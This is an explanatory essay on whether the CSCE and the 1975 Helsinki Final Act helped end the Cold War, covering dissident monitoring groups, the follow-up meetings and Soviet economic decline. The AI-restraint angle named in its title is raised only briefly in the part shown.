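# The Debate over the CSCE's Role in Ending the Cold War, and What It Implies for AI Restraint

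## What was the CSCE, and what exactly has to be explained?

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a series of meetings between East and West during the Cold War. It opened in Helsinki on 3 July 1973, continued in Geneva from that September until July 1975, and closed its first round in Helsinki on 1 August 1975, when the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The signatories took on political commitments but no legal ones. Some scholars nevertheless credit the Final Act with undermining communist rule in Eastern Europe and so helping to end the Cold War. Others point to Soviet economic decline, Western military pressure, or the choices of Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991. The dispute also bears on what a negotiation that needs years to produce results can do for AI restraint, meaning deliberate limits that states or companies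 accept on developing or deploying advanced AI.

### Who met, and what they wanted

Every European state except Albania and Andorra took part in the CSCE, as did the United States and Canada. They included both German states, neutrals such as Switzerland and Finland, and very small participants such as Malta, San Marino and the Holy See.

Soviet diplomats first proposed a European security conference in 1954, but little came of it until the late 1960s, as Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* (2010) recounts. On 17 March 1969 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, renewed the call in its Budapest Appeal, months after its armies had invaded Czechoslovakia to crush a reform movement. Soviet leaders wanted the rest of Europe to confirm the borders and governments that the Second World War had left behind. They also had a permanent pan-European organisation in mind, according to Bürgisser and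 Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (2026), an edition of 104 diplomatic documents from fifteen countries and two international organisations. Poland's communist government supported the plan because it wanted recognition of the Oder-Neisse line, Poland's post-war border with Germany. It resisted any agenda that would replace such questions with tourism and culture.

Western officials were wary of the proposed conference. French diplomats thought Moscow wanted the West to forget Czechoslovakia, and British intelligence judged the conference "an instrument of propaganda", according to a chronology from King's College London. The Italian ambassador in Moscow also doubted Soviet sincerity, but he thought a conference might loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe and advised Rome not to reject it out of hand.

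Once Western governments had agreed to negotiate, they insisted on adding "human contacts" to the agenda, which meant family reunification, travel, and the movement of information across the East-West divide. They also wanted wording that allowed borders to change peacefully. Their hopes were modest. Hakkarainen, in *1972–75*, quotes a West German state secretary who told colleagues in November 1972 that the conference would not bring security, since NATO (the Western military alliance) already provided it, and would hardly bring more co-operation than they could expect anyway. It did offer West Germany a first appearance on a large international stage as an equal. The American motive had even less to do with the agenda. Snyder finds that Washington took part to keep its alliance united and to preserve détente, the relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union, and stayed out of most of the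 daily bargaining.

### What they signed

CSCE negotiators sorted their subjects into three groups, which they called baskets. The *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975) keeps that arrangement and adds a chapter on the Mediterranean and another on follow-up.

| Basket | Contents |
|---|---|
| I: Security | Ten principles for relations between states; confidence-building measures, which are rules on notifying and observing military activities (later negotiators added inspection) |
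| II: Economic co-operation | Trade, industry, science, technology, environment |
| III: Humanitarian and other fields | Human contacts, information, culture, education |

Much of the later argument concerns a few sentences in Basket I. In Principle III the states declared one another's frontiers inviolable and promised not to assault them, which was what Soviet leaders had come for. But Principle I allows frontiers to change "by peaceful means and by agreement", so the signatories ruled out conquest and left room for a negotiated change, such as the reunification of Germany.

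Principle VI forbids direct or indirect intervention in the internal affairs of another participating state. A Soviet diplomat could cite it whenever a Western government complained about political prisoners. The principle also applies to states "regardless of their mutual relations", which on a plain reading forbade the Soviet Union to invade its allies, as it had in 1968. In Principle VII the states agreed to respect human rights, among them people's freedom to think, believe and worship as they choose, and confirmed the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights and duties in this field". The negotiators never settled what should happen when a complaint under Principle VII looked like interference under Principle VI. They wrote that all ten principles apply equally and that readers should interpret each in light of the others, so both sides could quote the same document.

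The Final Act is not a treaty. The signatories declared it ineligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which covers treaties, and no parliament had to ratify it. But they promised to implement it, to publish the text in every participating state, and to make it known as widely as possible. The promise to publish and publicize the text obliged communist governments to show the human-rights language to their own populations, including the people who later formed groups to monitor compliance.

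The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973) set the conference's rules before it opened, and these rules shaped the content of the agreement. The central rule was consensus. A decision passed only if no representative raised an objection and called it an obstacle to the decision, so Malta had the same veto as the Soviet Union. This made the work very slow (Snyder cites a count of 4,700 proposals, drafts and papers and 2,500 formal sessions), but it also linked the baskets. A Soviet delegation that wanted language on frontiers needed the consent of Western delegations that wanted language on human contacts, and each side could hold up the whole package. After 1975 the same rule protected what was already in the text, because no government could remove a commitment on its own.

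The last chapter provided for follow-up meetings but scheduled only one, at Belgrade in 1977, and left the delegates there to arrange any others. Three took place before the Cold War ended, in Belgrade (1977-78), Madrid (1980-83) and Vienna (1986-89). At each, governments reviewed compliance and negotiated over new commitments. A separate CSCE negotiation, the Stockholm Conference of 1984-86, dealt with confidence-building measures.

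### What people expected in 1975

Most people at the time expected very little of the Final Act. While the Geneva delegations were finishing the text in July 1975, a young British diplomat, Roy Reeve, circulated a parody, the "Ultimate Act", in which the participating states declared that they had committed themselves to nothing. Bürgisser and Zala, who found the parody in the Swiss archives, see no real enthusiasm for the results among diplomats, politicians or the public that summer.

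Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, gave the best-known verdict on the conference. "They can write it in Swahili for all I care," he told his staff in December 1974, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger’s Staff Meeting*, adding that the conference "can never end up with a meaningful document". Later writers sometimes read the remark more narrowly. *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025), for example, presents it as a dismissal of Basket III. But the minutes show that Kissinger was speaking of the conference as a whole, and that a little earlier he had to ask what Basket One was. He was angry that the French had just signed a communiqué with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, without warning Washington.

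Kissinger was bored by the Final Act, but public opinion in the United States was hostile to it. Snyder reports that a sample of White House mail contained 558 letters against the agreement and 32 in favour. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial begging President Gerald Ford not to go to Helsinki, and Ronald Reagan, then a former governor of California, accused Ford of approving the enslavement of Eastern Europe. Many critics wrongly believed that the Final Act recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In France, the *Le Monde* commentator André Fontaine, whom Baudet quotes, called the document a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read". According to Pap, dissidents in the East at first saw it as a Western capitulation.

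A few people did see value in it. A *Los Angeles Times* editorial of July 1975 reported a view that the declaration set up a code of conduct which the Soviet Union could not ignore without being called to account. Ford himself argued that the West would lose little if it failed, and that success might improve lives in Eastern Europe. Because these were minority opinions, it is hard to believe that Western leaders designed the Final Act to undermine communist rule. It may still have done so, since a document can have effects that nearly all its signatories failed to foresee, but hindsight can just as easily credit it with effects it never had.

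### Three outcomes under one name

"The end of the Cold War" is a poorly defined event to explain, because people disagree about what ended and when. Blanton's *The End of the Cold War* collects the rival dates. The columnist Charles Krauthammer chose midnight on 31 December 1991, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Gorbachev's spokesman said that the two sides had buried the Cold War at sea off Malta, where Gorbachev met President George H. W. Bush in December 1989. Robert Hutchings, who worked in Bush's White House, thought that it had no certain end date. The Wilson Center's *The Fifteenth Anniversary of the End of the Soviet Union* summarises remarks in which Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, chose December 1988.

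It helps to separate three outcomes. Between 1986 and 1988 the Soviet leadership began to retrench, deliberately reducing its military and foreign commitments, and reached arms agreements with the West. In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons under strict on-site inspection, and a year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its troops unilaterally.

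In 1989 communist parties lost power across Eastern Europe. In June the trade-union movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Polish Senate. Hungary then opened its border to East Germans heading west, and the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November. Communist parties in Czechoslovakia and Romania also lost power before the end of the year.

In 1991 the Soviet Union itself broke up. Hardliners attempted a coup in August but failed. Boris Yeltsin, the elected leader of the Russian republic, then joined the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus in rejecting the treaty Gorbachev hoped would hold the union together, and the Soviet flag came down over the Kremlin on 25 December.

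An explanation may account well for one of these events and badly for another. American pressure might account for the arms agreement of 1987, but it is a weak explanation for the Soviet break-up in 1991. Matlock points out in *Perestroika and the End of the Cold War* (2021) that Bush strongly endorsed Gorbachev's plan that year to keep twelve of the republics in a voluntary federation, and he attributes the break-up to internal tensions. Matlock took part in the diplomacy and has an interest in its success, but Bush's position is still evidence against the view that Washington forced the dissolution. Gorbachev's intentions may explain why Soviet troops stayed in barracks in 1989. They cannot directly explain the loss of a state he was trying to save, though his reforms may have brought it about against his wishes.

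The three outcomes are still connected. Suri's survey of the scholarship, *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (2002), treats the Soviet collapse as a later part of the same process that ended the superpower conflict. A leadership that is cutting its forces abroad is less likely to send tanks into Warsaw, so whatever caused the retrenchment may also help explain the events of 1989, though anyone who argues this has to show the link.

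### Kinds of cause

Much of the disagreement over Helsinki comes from people using "cause" in different senses. A necessary cause is one the event cannot happen without. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, although most houses are full of oxygen and never burn. A sufficient cause brings the event about by itself. Cutting the mains supply is sufficient to put out the ceiling lights, although a bulb can also fail on its own. A contributing cause combines with others to make an event more likely or more severe, as ice on the road contributes to a crash when the driver was also speeding.

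Explaining the end of the Cold War also requires separating what caused it from what only affected its timing or form. If a tree is rotten, a storm may affect when it falls and a rope may affect where, but it would have fallen anyway. Suri takes roughly this view of the Cold War, arguing that Soviet weakness and outside pressure made some major change almost unavoidable, but that the conflict did not have to end exactly as it did. A factor that affected only the form of the ending might still have saved a great many lives. On 4 June 1989, the day Poles voted their government out, Chinese troops crushed the demonstrations around Tiananmen Square.

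A supposed cause may also be endogenous, meaning that it is mostly the product of another cause under study. Suppose that a firm cannot pay its debts, and its owners hire a new manager with orders to sell the factories. The manager carries out the sale, but listing the manager and the debts as two separate causes would count one thing twice. Several explanations of the Soviet retreat may have the same problem. If economic decline produced Gorbachev's ideas, or drove his government to accept human-rights commitments, then the ideas and commitments were intermediate steps and deserve less independent credit.

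Historians cannot rerun the 1980s, so they test such claims with counterfactuals, which are reasoned statements about what would have happened if one factor had been absent. Blanton cites a warning by Timothy Garton Ash, a British historian who witnessed the revolutions of 1989, against "retrospective determinism", the assumption that things had to turn out as they did.

### Four rival explanations

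The economic explanation is that slowing growth and a widening technological lag left Soviet leaders unable to afford their empire and the arms race. The military explanation is that Western rearmament under Reagan, including his plan for a space-based missile shield, raised the cost of competition until Moscow gave way. A third group of scholars emphasises Gorbachev, arguing that another leader in the same circumstances could have held on. In their view, he acted on "new thinking", a set of foreign-policy ideas that put mutual security and political means before military strength. The Helsinki effect, named after a 2001 book by the political scientist Daniel Thomas, is the thesis that the Final Act's human-rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communist rule.

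## How could a non-binding text weaken one-party rule?

In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), Daniel Thomas argues that the Final Act undermined communist rule by changing the agenda of East-West relations and giving scattered opposition groups a common platform. He does not deny that other factors mattered, but he disputes realism, the school of international relations that explains governments' actions by their power and interests and expects little from unenforceable promises. Thomas, a constructivist, holds that a norm a government has publicly accepted can change what that government is able to do, even if no court or army enforces it.

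The historian Sarah Snyder shifted the emphasis from norms to people. Her book *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) follows the Helsinki network of monitors in the East and the campaigners, legislators and diplomats in the West who took up their cases. In his *Book Review*, Bloed highlighted her description of these groups as "the 36th player" beside the 35 states. He had helped to set up the Netherlands Helsinki Committee himself, but he thought she slightly overrated the groups' influence on Soviet change under Gorbachev.

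Together, the two accounts describe a sequence in which communist governments print the text and citizens form groups that cite it. The groups send reports to the West, where diplomats use them to name victims at the follow-up meetings. Western governments then make trade or arms agreements depend on better treatment, and the communist governments make concessions. If any step failed, what happened afterwards needs another explanation.

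### The printed text and the groups that cited it

On 2 August 1975 *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's daily, printed the Final Act in full. Soviet dissidents disagreed about its value, as Ernst Wawra reports in Peter and Wentker's conference volume *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt* (2012). Some were disappointed because they found the wording vague and thought it fell well short of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Others saw another place to direct their appeals, besides the United Nations and world opinion. They had given up appealing to their own government after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

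So new rights can't have been the Final Act's attraction, but it did carry Brezhnev's signature and provide for the review at Belgrade. *Bridging the East–West Divide* (Snyder 2011) counts the follow-up mechanism among the elements that gave the CSCE its surprising influence.

Nine months passed before anyone in Moscow organised around the text. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov held a press conference in the flat of Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, to announce the Moscow Helsinki Group, which would promote the fulfilment of the Helsinki accords. Orlov and his ten co-founders came from campaigns that had mostly run separately, including those for national minorities, religious believers and the refuseniks, the mainly Jewish citizens whom the authorities barred from emigrating.

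The group's members took complaints from citizens, many of whom had heard of the group on Western radio and some of whom travelled to Moscow to find a member in person. They checked each complaint where they could, then wrote a document that listed the passages of the Final Act and of Soviet law the authorities had broken and ended with an appeal to the signatory states. They sent 35 copies by registered mail, one to Brezhnev and the rest to the embassies of the other signatories. In six years they produced 195 documents, on subjects from the abuse of psychiatry to the right to choose where one lives.

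Other activists copied them, founding Helsinki groups in Ukraine and Lithuania in November 1976, in Georgia in January 1977 and in Armenia that April. Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia was more loosely organized. Snyder, in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009), describes it as a grass-roots effort that drew attention to the contradictions between Czechoslovak law, what the government had signed in Helsinki and life in the country. The playwright Václav Havel was one of its spokesmen.

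In Poland the connection is weaker. The country had the largest opposition movement in the Soviet bloc, and an opposition committee known as KSS-KOR already existed there. Its members began to organise a Helsinki committee only in September 1979, after an American visitor, Jeri Laber, suggested it. (A few years later she advised against founding one in Hungary, because she feared for the activists' safety.) The Final Act was still of some use in Poland. According to Gunter Dehnert's chapter in Peter and Wentker, Solidarity's office abroad recalled in 1983 that the union's negotiators had cited the Act when they argued for legal recognition. The office was lobbying CSCE governments at the time and had reason to flatter them, but it seems unlikely to have invented this.

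### What happened to the monitors

The KGB, the Soviet security service, declared the Moscow group illegal on 15 May 1976, three days after its founding, according to Badalassi and Snyder's *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*. In a November memorandum, the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told the party's Central Committee that his officers were taking steps to compromise the members and end their "hostile activity". A second memorandum, dated 5 January 1977 and listed in the Bukovsky Archive's *Helsinki groups* (2018), extended the measures to the new groups in Ukraine and Lithuania. On 20 January Andropov and the chief prosecutor got approval to arrest the leading members.

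That was the day Jimmy Carter became US president, promising to put human rights at the centre of foreign policy. In his chapter in Peter and Wentker, the historian Douglas Selvage interprets the arrests as partly meant to show Carter that pressure would not work. The November memorandum makes it unlikely that Carter's campaign provoked them.

Soviet courts sentenced ten members of the Moscow group between May 1978 and April 1982. Their sentences totalled 54 years in prisons and labour camps and 40 years of internal exile, or compulsory residence in a distant part of the country. Orlov received seven years of camp and five of exile for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", and Anatoly Marchenko received ten and five on the same charge. The authorities pushed other members to emigrate, and stripped one, Petro Grigorenko, of his citizenship while he was abroad for medical treatment. By the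 end of 1981 only three members were at liberty in the Soviet Union: the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova, the mathematician Naum Meiman and Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner. They announced on 6 September 1982 that the group was ending its work. Kalistratova was 75, and prosecutors had already opened a case against her.

According to Pap's summary, Selvage found in the files of the KGB and the Stasi, the East German security service, that the security services had crushed organised dissent almost everywhere in the Soviet bloc by 1980-82. In Poland, this was done through the martial law that General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed in December 1981. But the security services failed to break up the network that connected dissidents with the West. Western campaigners kept lobbying, and the communist governments could not ignore them entirely because they needed Western credit and wanted arms agreements. Selvage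 calls this "transformation by linkage".

From 1975 the KGB sent its allies regular reports on what it called ideological subversion. Selvage's *Defining the Ideological 'Enemy'* shows that more than half of the report for the second half of 1975 dealt with Western efforts to exploit the Final Act's provisions on human rights and human contacts. The KGB was worried within months of the signing, so it is hard to argue that historians invented the danger later. The reports are much weaker evidence that the danger was real, because an agency whose job is to find enemies will tend to find them. Each report ran to about fourteen pages and usually spent at least a page on the NTS, a Russian émigré organisation that had worked with Nazi Germany during the war. The NTS plays no part in any of the rival explanations of the Soviet retreat.

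The closure of the Moscow group is awkward for the Helsinki effect. If norms protect people who invoke them, the monitors should have been safer than other dissidents, and they plainly were not. The usual reply is that the arrests strengthened the campaign. Robert Bernstein, an American publisher who helped to lead it, remarked in 1979 that nothing had drawn more attention to abuses in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia than the persecution of the monitors. He may well be right, but that means the effect depended on people being imprisoned and on someone outside keeping track of them.

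### Getting the reports to people who could use them

Two American bodies did most of this work. The first was the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the US Helsinki Commission, which Congress created in 1976 over the objections of the State Department and the White House. Its members included legislators and executive branch officials. Its staff translated the Moscow group's documents and passed them to other CSCE governments.

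The second was Helsinki Watch, a private organisation that later grew into Human Rights Watch. Snyder traces it to a suggestion by Arthur Goldberg, who had led the American delegation at the Belgrade follow-up meeting. Goldberg also helped secure $400,000 from the Ford Foundation for the organisation's first two years. Its staff collected testimony from recent emigrants and the Eastern groups, wrote detailed reports, and tried to make remote prisoners recognisable to American newspaper readers. One report had two photographs of Orlov on its cover, smiling in 1977 before his arrest and weary in exile seven years later.

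The network's connections were weak. When Helsinki Watch telephoned the Moscow group at a public ceremony in July 1979, Bonner spoke briefly before the line went dead. Only some of Helsinki Watch's letters reached Czechoslovakia, and in late 1981 a dissident there told Laber, by then its executive director, that he had assumed the organisation was dormant. In November 1982 Helsinki Watch and seven other national committees formed the International Helsinki Federation. Some of these committees consisted of one concerned person. The Moscow group had dissolved two months earlier, so the Western half of the network was becoming better organised just as it lost its main Soviet source.

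Poland supplied the best material of those years. The underground Polish Helsinki Committee compiled a 600-page report on the first year of martial law, and Solidarity's representative abroad, Jerzy Milewski, took it to the Madrid follow-up meeting in March 1983. According to Dehnert, he had to approach each delegation separately because there was no secretariat that could distribute the report. Only the Dutch, British, Belgian, American and West German delegations received his party without difficulty, and the others got their copies by post.

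Milewski's experience fits Andrei Zagorski's finding, also summarised by Pap, that campaigners never gained direct access to the CSCE. Any influence they had went through Western governments, and even a later complaints procedure, the Human Dimension Mechanism, was open only to states. Badalassi and Snyder write that private organisations could attend official discussions in Vienna from 1986. Both claims can be true only if attending fell well short of taking part, but they do not conflict for the years before 1986.

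A report from Moscow or Warsaw therefore had an effect only if a diplomat chose to use it, and many were slow to do so. In 1981 Laber described her travels in Eastern Europe to fourteen ambassadors from NATO and neutral states at a lunch in Madrid. It seemed to her that many of them were thinking about the individual victims for the first time. Max Kampelman, who led the American delegation at Madrid, observed that West European diplomats faced no public pressure at home to challenge the Eastern governments on human rights.

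Private groups that depended on governments also risked being seen as their instruments. In 1979 the KGB told its allies that the Carter administration had decided to hand its human-rights campaign to private organisations. Selvage concedes that there was some truth in this, given Goldberg's part in founding Helsinki Watch. Aryeh Neier, its vice-chair, pushed for the international federation partly so that people would not take Helsinki Watch for "a creature of the Reagan administration".

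### Naming names at Belgrade

On 18 October 1977, in a working session at Belgrade, Goldberg read aloud a complaint from *L'Humanité*, the French Communist Party's newspaper, that Czechoslovakia had barred the paper's reporters from the trial of four Charter 77 supporters. Diplomats customarily deplored violations without saying which government had committed them, so Goldberg broke with custom by naming Czechoslovakia. He later raised the plight of the Moscow Helsinki Group. He named seven people in all at Belgrade. At Madrid, the American delegation named 65 in the last months of 1980 alone, and some of its allies named people too.

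Selvage's account in Peter and Wentker differs from the common view among historians that the reports gained political force at this point. Early in 1977 Soviet leaders signaled that they would not sign a new Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) treaty while Carter's campaign continued. Carter gave ground by leaving a second letter from Sakharov unanswered and not receiving the wife of Anatoly Shcharansky, a jailed member of the Moscow group. In August a committee of senior officials agreed that Carter should avoid public criticism of Soviet abuses before the Belgrade meeting.

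Goldberg later told the West German ambassador that human rights had practically disappeared from the bilateral talks. His task, he said, was to take a hard line at a lower level, which would help win votes in Congress for the arms treaty. He called SALT the main driving force of détente and said Belgrade was "meaningless" by comparison. So the link between arms talks and human rights existed in 1977, but it worked in the Soviet Union's favour.

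The meeting ended in March 1978 with a short document that contained no new commitments on human rights or human contacts, because the Soviet side had blocked them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, explained to the American secretary of state that his government would not allow another document that others could use as a basis for attacks on it. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to fear another such document if the Final Act had been harmless.

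Washington's allies thought public naming was a mistake. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, said in March 1977 that his country had received 80,000 resettlers from the East since Helsinki and that he did not want to endanger the flow by quarrelling in public. By an American intelligence estimate, more than 57,000 people came in 1978. The names that Goldberg and Kampelman read out never led to departures on that scale. West Germany also had its own treaties and growing trade with the Eastern governments, so the CSCE was only partly responsible, and most of the people who left were not dissidents. But measured by how many lives changed before 1986, quiet bargaining over Basket III has a better record than public argument over Principle VII.

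### What Soviet leaders would pay for at Madrid

By the time the Madrid meeting opened in November 1980, the Soviet leadership wanted a European disarmament conference, which it could convene only with the consent of all the CSCE states. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe in 1983 unless talks first reduced the Soviet ones. Soviet leaders hoped the conference would turn Western opinion against the American missiles. They also wanted to keep up their trade with Western Europe, since President Carter had imposed sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

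In July 1980, before the meeting started, Soviet officials suggested to their allies that the bloc might offer concessions by making family reunification and cross-border marriages easier, speeding up visas and improving conditions for visiting journalists. By June 1981 the negotiators had unofficially agreed that governments would normally decide on family reunification and marriage applications within six months, and that nobody would lose a job or housing for reapplying after a refusal.

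Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, saw the danger. East Germany had no legal basis for emigration, and its authorities arrested people who kept applying. In July 1981 Mielke went to Moscow with a prepared question about how to respond to compromises that would widen the enemy's influence. Andropov replied that the West attached the greatest importance to Basket III and that there was a chance of getting the disarmament conference. This exchange is the best single piece of evidence for the later links of the chain, because Andropov ran the KGB, was speaking privately to a close ally, and was accepting a risk at home to get the conference.

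Fear of losing Western trade and goodwill restrained Andropov over Poland as well. At a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 10 December 1981, he argued against sending Soviet troops because economic and political sanctions would be very hard on the Soviet Union. Mikhail Suslov said that an invasion would ruin the Soviet peace campaign. Jaruzelski imposed martial law with Polish forces instead. Avoiding an invasion probably saved lives, and in that sense limited repression, but Solidarity was still outlawed.

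Martial law in Poland stopped serious bargaining at Madrid for most of 1982. When it resumed in November, the NATO states demanded much more, including free trade unions, encouragement for private monitors of human rights, and an end to the jamming of foreign radio. The neutral states drafted a compromise in March 1983 that weakened some of these demands and dropped others, including any explicit right to monitor compliance. Soviet diplomats accepted the draft in May, but the Americans held out for more. The concluding document of September 1983 promised workers the right to form trade unions, but only "in compliance with the law of the State", and Polish law banned Solidarity.

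 Solidarity's office abroad nevertheless judged that independent organisations now had a more solid foundation than the Final Act alone had given them.

Some dissidents doubted that words were the best way to put pressure on their governments. Ivan Havel, the brother of the imprisoned playwright Václav Havel, told Laber in 1981 that publicity mattered but that economic pressure might do more to influence the Czechoslovak government.

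### One prisoner's case, from the text to an offer of release

Shcharansky's case involved every link in this chain. He was a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which tried to hold the Soviet government to the printed text. The police arrested him in early 1977, on Andropov's personal order. That September Carter raised his name with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who called him "some microscopic dot on the landscape". A month later Goldberg brought up the treatment of the group at Belgrade. None of this helped him, and in July 1978 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and ten in labour camps for treason and anti-Soviet agitation.

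At Madrid, the United States linked prisoners' cases to a Soviet interest. In November 1981 President Reagan wrote to Brezhnev that action on Shcharansky and a few other cases would help the negotiations there. Kampelman told the US Helsinki Commission in March 1982 that if he could get a few hundred people out of jail, he would be a little less firm about the sentences in the document.

Early in 1983 Kampelman began confidential talks with Sergei Kondrashev, the deputy head of the Soviet delegation and a KGB officer who knew Andropov, by then the Soviet leader. The KGB summoned Shcharansky's mother, treated her politely and allowed her to exchange letters with her son. Kondrashev then indicated that the government would release Shcharansky if he made a formal request. Kampelman drafted one that cited poor health and avoided the word "pardon", and Kondrashev approved it. When his mother showed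 him the letter on 5 July, Shcharansky refused to sign. He said the authorities had arrested him illegally and, if anything, owed him an apology. He stayed in prison until February 1986, when the Soviet government released him in a prisoner exchange in Berlin.

The same talks produced one clear success. Seven Pentecostal Christians from Siberia had pushed past the guards of the American embassy in Moscow in 1978 and had lived in its basement ever since. Reagan raised their case with Dobrynin, promising not to crow if the Soviet side helped, and Kampelman later raised it with Kondrashev. One of the seven, Lidiya Vashchenko, had left the embassy after a hunger strike, and in March 1983 officials in Siberia told her to apply to emigrate to Israel. She arrived there on 8 April. The other six left the embassy four days later, and by 26 June both families, more than 60 people, had left the country.

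The Madrid meeting gave the two governments a private channel and gave Soviet leaders a reason to use it, in the months when they most wanted a concluding document. But Reagan's parallel approach to Dobrynin makes it impossible to say how much the CSCE contributed to the result. The Pentecostals owed little to the earlier links, because they had become famous by getting into an embassy and no monitoring group had to discover them. In both cases the Soviet government was willing to release individuals without changing the laws under which it held them.

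### Would it have happened without Helsinki?

Soviet dissent was about fifteen years old when Orlov founded his group. The KGB's report on subversion for 1974, which predates the Final Act, covers Western radio stations, Jewish organisations, nationalists in the Soviet republics and Christian groups. Timothy Garton Ash dismissed the CSCE's supposed effect on Eastern societies as a "Helsinki myth". As Peter and Wentker summarise him, he attributes the upheavals to economic and social conditions inside the communist countries and to the courage of the opposition, and ranks Western policy second or third.

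Thomas can grant that dissent came before the Final Act, because his claim is about what the Act added to it. The make-up of the Moscow group supports his claim. Refuseniks, Ukrainian nationalists and Pentecostals wanted different things, but the Act covered emigration, religion and individual rights, so it gave them grounds for a joint complaint and 34 foreign governments to send it to. It is hard to know whether they would have found another common text. They had the Universal Declaration for years and did not build a comparable set of groups around it, which is some evidence that they would not have.

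Samuel Moyn's objection is harder to answer. In *The Last Utopia* (2010), one of the books that Pap credits with placing Helsinki within a wider change in political language, Moyn argues that human rights became a mass cause only in the 1970s, as people lost faith in older programmes such as socialism. On this view, the Final Act benefited from a change it had not caused. The biographies in Snyder's paper fit this argument rather well. Bernstein came to the cause through Soviet censorship in the early 1970s, and Laber through an article on torture and a local chapter of Amnesty International. Carter's policy grew partly out of his own experience of the civil rights movement and American disgust with Kissinger's diplomacy. Even before the Final Act existed, Congress had passed the Jackson-Vanik Amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal trade terms to communist countries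 that restricted emigration.

Without the Final Act, there would still have been Soviet prisoners, Americans who cared about them and a Congress ready to use trade as leverage. But there would have been no recurring meeting that had human rights on its agenda by prior agreement and that Soviet leaders had their own reasons not to abandon. At Belgrade the Soviet delegate threatened to walk out but stayed. At Madrid his successors sat through almost three years of criticism because they wanted the disarmament conference. General enthusiasm for human rights doesn't explain why the Soviets stayed, and Thomas and Snyder are more convincing on this point.

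Their case is weaker on what pressed Soviet leaders to make concessions. They made concessions at Madrid because they feared the missiles and needed Western trade, and made none at Belgrade, where they had less to gain. To that extent, the Helsinki effect depended on economic weakness and military rivalry, which help explain why Soviet leaders conceded anything. The concessions included exit visas and the release of prisoners partly because of the Final Act and the people who used it.

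By the start of 1986, the Final Act had done communist governments little harm. Orlov was in exile, Marchenko was in prison, Solidarity was still illegal and no communist party in the bloc had lost power. If the Final Act did weaken one-party rule, most of the evidence has to come from the years that followed, when the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted reform.

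## How far did economic decline force the Soviet retreat?

At Madrid, Soviet diplomats made concessions partly because their government needed Western trade. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, apply similar reasoning to the whole Soviet retreat. They argue that the old foreign policy cost more every year while the economy that paid for it grew more slowly, and that by the later 1980s almost any leadership in Moscow would probably have scaled it back.

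The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain why Soviet leaders retrenched in foreign policy instead of carrying on as before, and why they opened the country to the world economy at the same time. They don't try to explain the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. They count only economic costs. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it safer for Moscow to cut back, but Brooks and Wohlforth leave them out because little about them changed in those years.

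### One percentage point a year

Soviet growth slowed steadily after 1960 and dropped sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew on average one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Brooks and Wohlforth take this figure from CIA estimates, which probably overstated Soviet growth.

Even a one-point gap in annual growth adds up over time. The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of the American level in 1970. If the American economy then grew by 3 per cent a year and the Soviet one by 2 per cent, each year's ratio would be 1.02/1.03, or about 99 per cent, of the previous year's. Soviet output would be about 52 per cent of the American level after ten years and about 47 per cent after twenty.

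Most of that fall came after 1985. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, reports a 1984 CIA estimate that put Soviet output at 55 per cent of the American level, down from 58 per cent in 1975. (Angus Maddison, an authority on such measurements, later put the Soviet peak at only about 45 per cent.) The United States and its allies had produced three times as much as the Warsaw Pact in 1960, and the CIA's figures for 1970 and 1980 showed much the same ratio. The Soviet bloc had long been far poorer than its rivals, and a government can tolerate that for a long time if people believe it is catching up. In 1961 the party had made overtaking America by the end of the decade an official goal, but by 1985 the prospect of catching up was gone.

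Brooks and Wohlforth compare the Soviet Union with Britain, whose economy grew by 56 per cent between 1893 and 1913 while Germany's grew by 90 per cent. They put the gap in annual growth at 0.8 percentage points, though the totals work out to about one. The gap alarmed the British elite, and the government reduced its commitments and sought better relations with its rivals, including Germany. It is an odd case to rely on heavily, since Britain and Germany were at war by 1914, but it does suggest that a gap of this size can alarm a government.

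Trachtenberg explains that Western economists had worked out by the late 1960s why Soviet growth was slowing. Soviet planners had expanded output mainly by adding workers and machines. Once the workforce was growing slowly, they could keep output growing at the old rate only by increasing the stock of machines faster than output, which meant investing an ever larger share of national income. By CIA estimates, that share rose from about 23 per cent in the late 1950s to about 27 per cent in 1969. The planners could have avoided this if the same workers and machines had produced more each year. But according to the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s to 0.8 per cent in the 1960s and 0.1 per cent in the 1970s, and productivity declined slightly between 1980 and 1987. That left very little new output to divide among investment,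 consumers and the armed forces.

### The army and the allies

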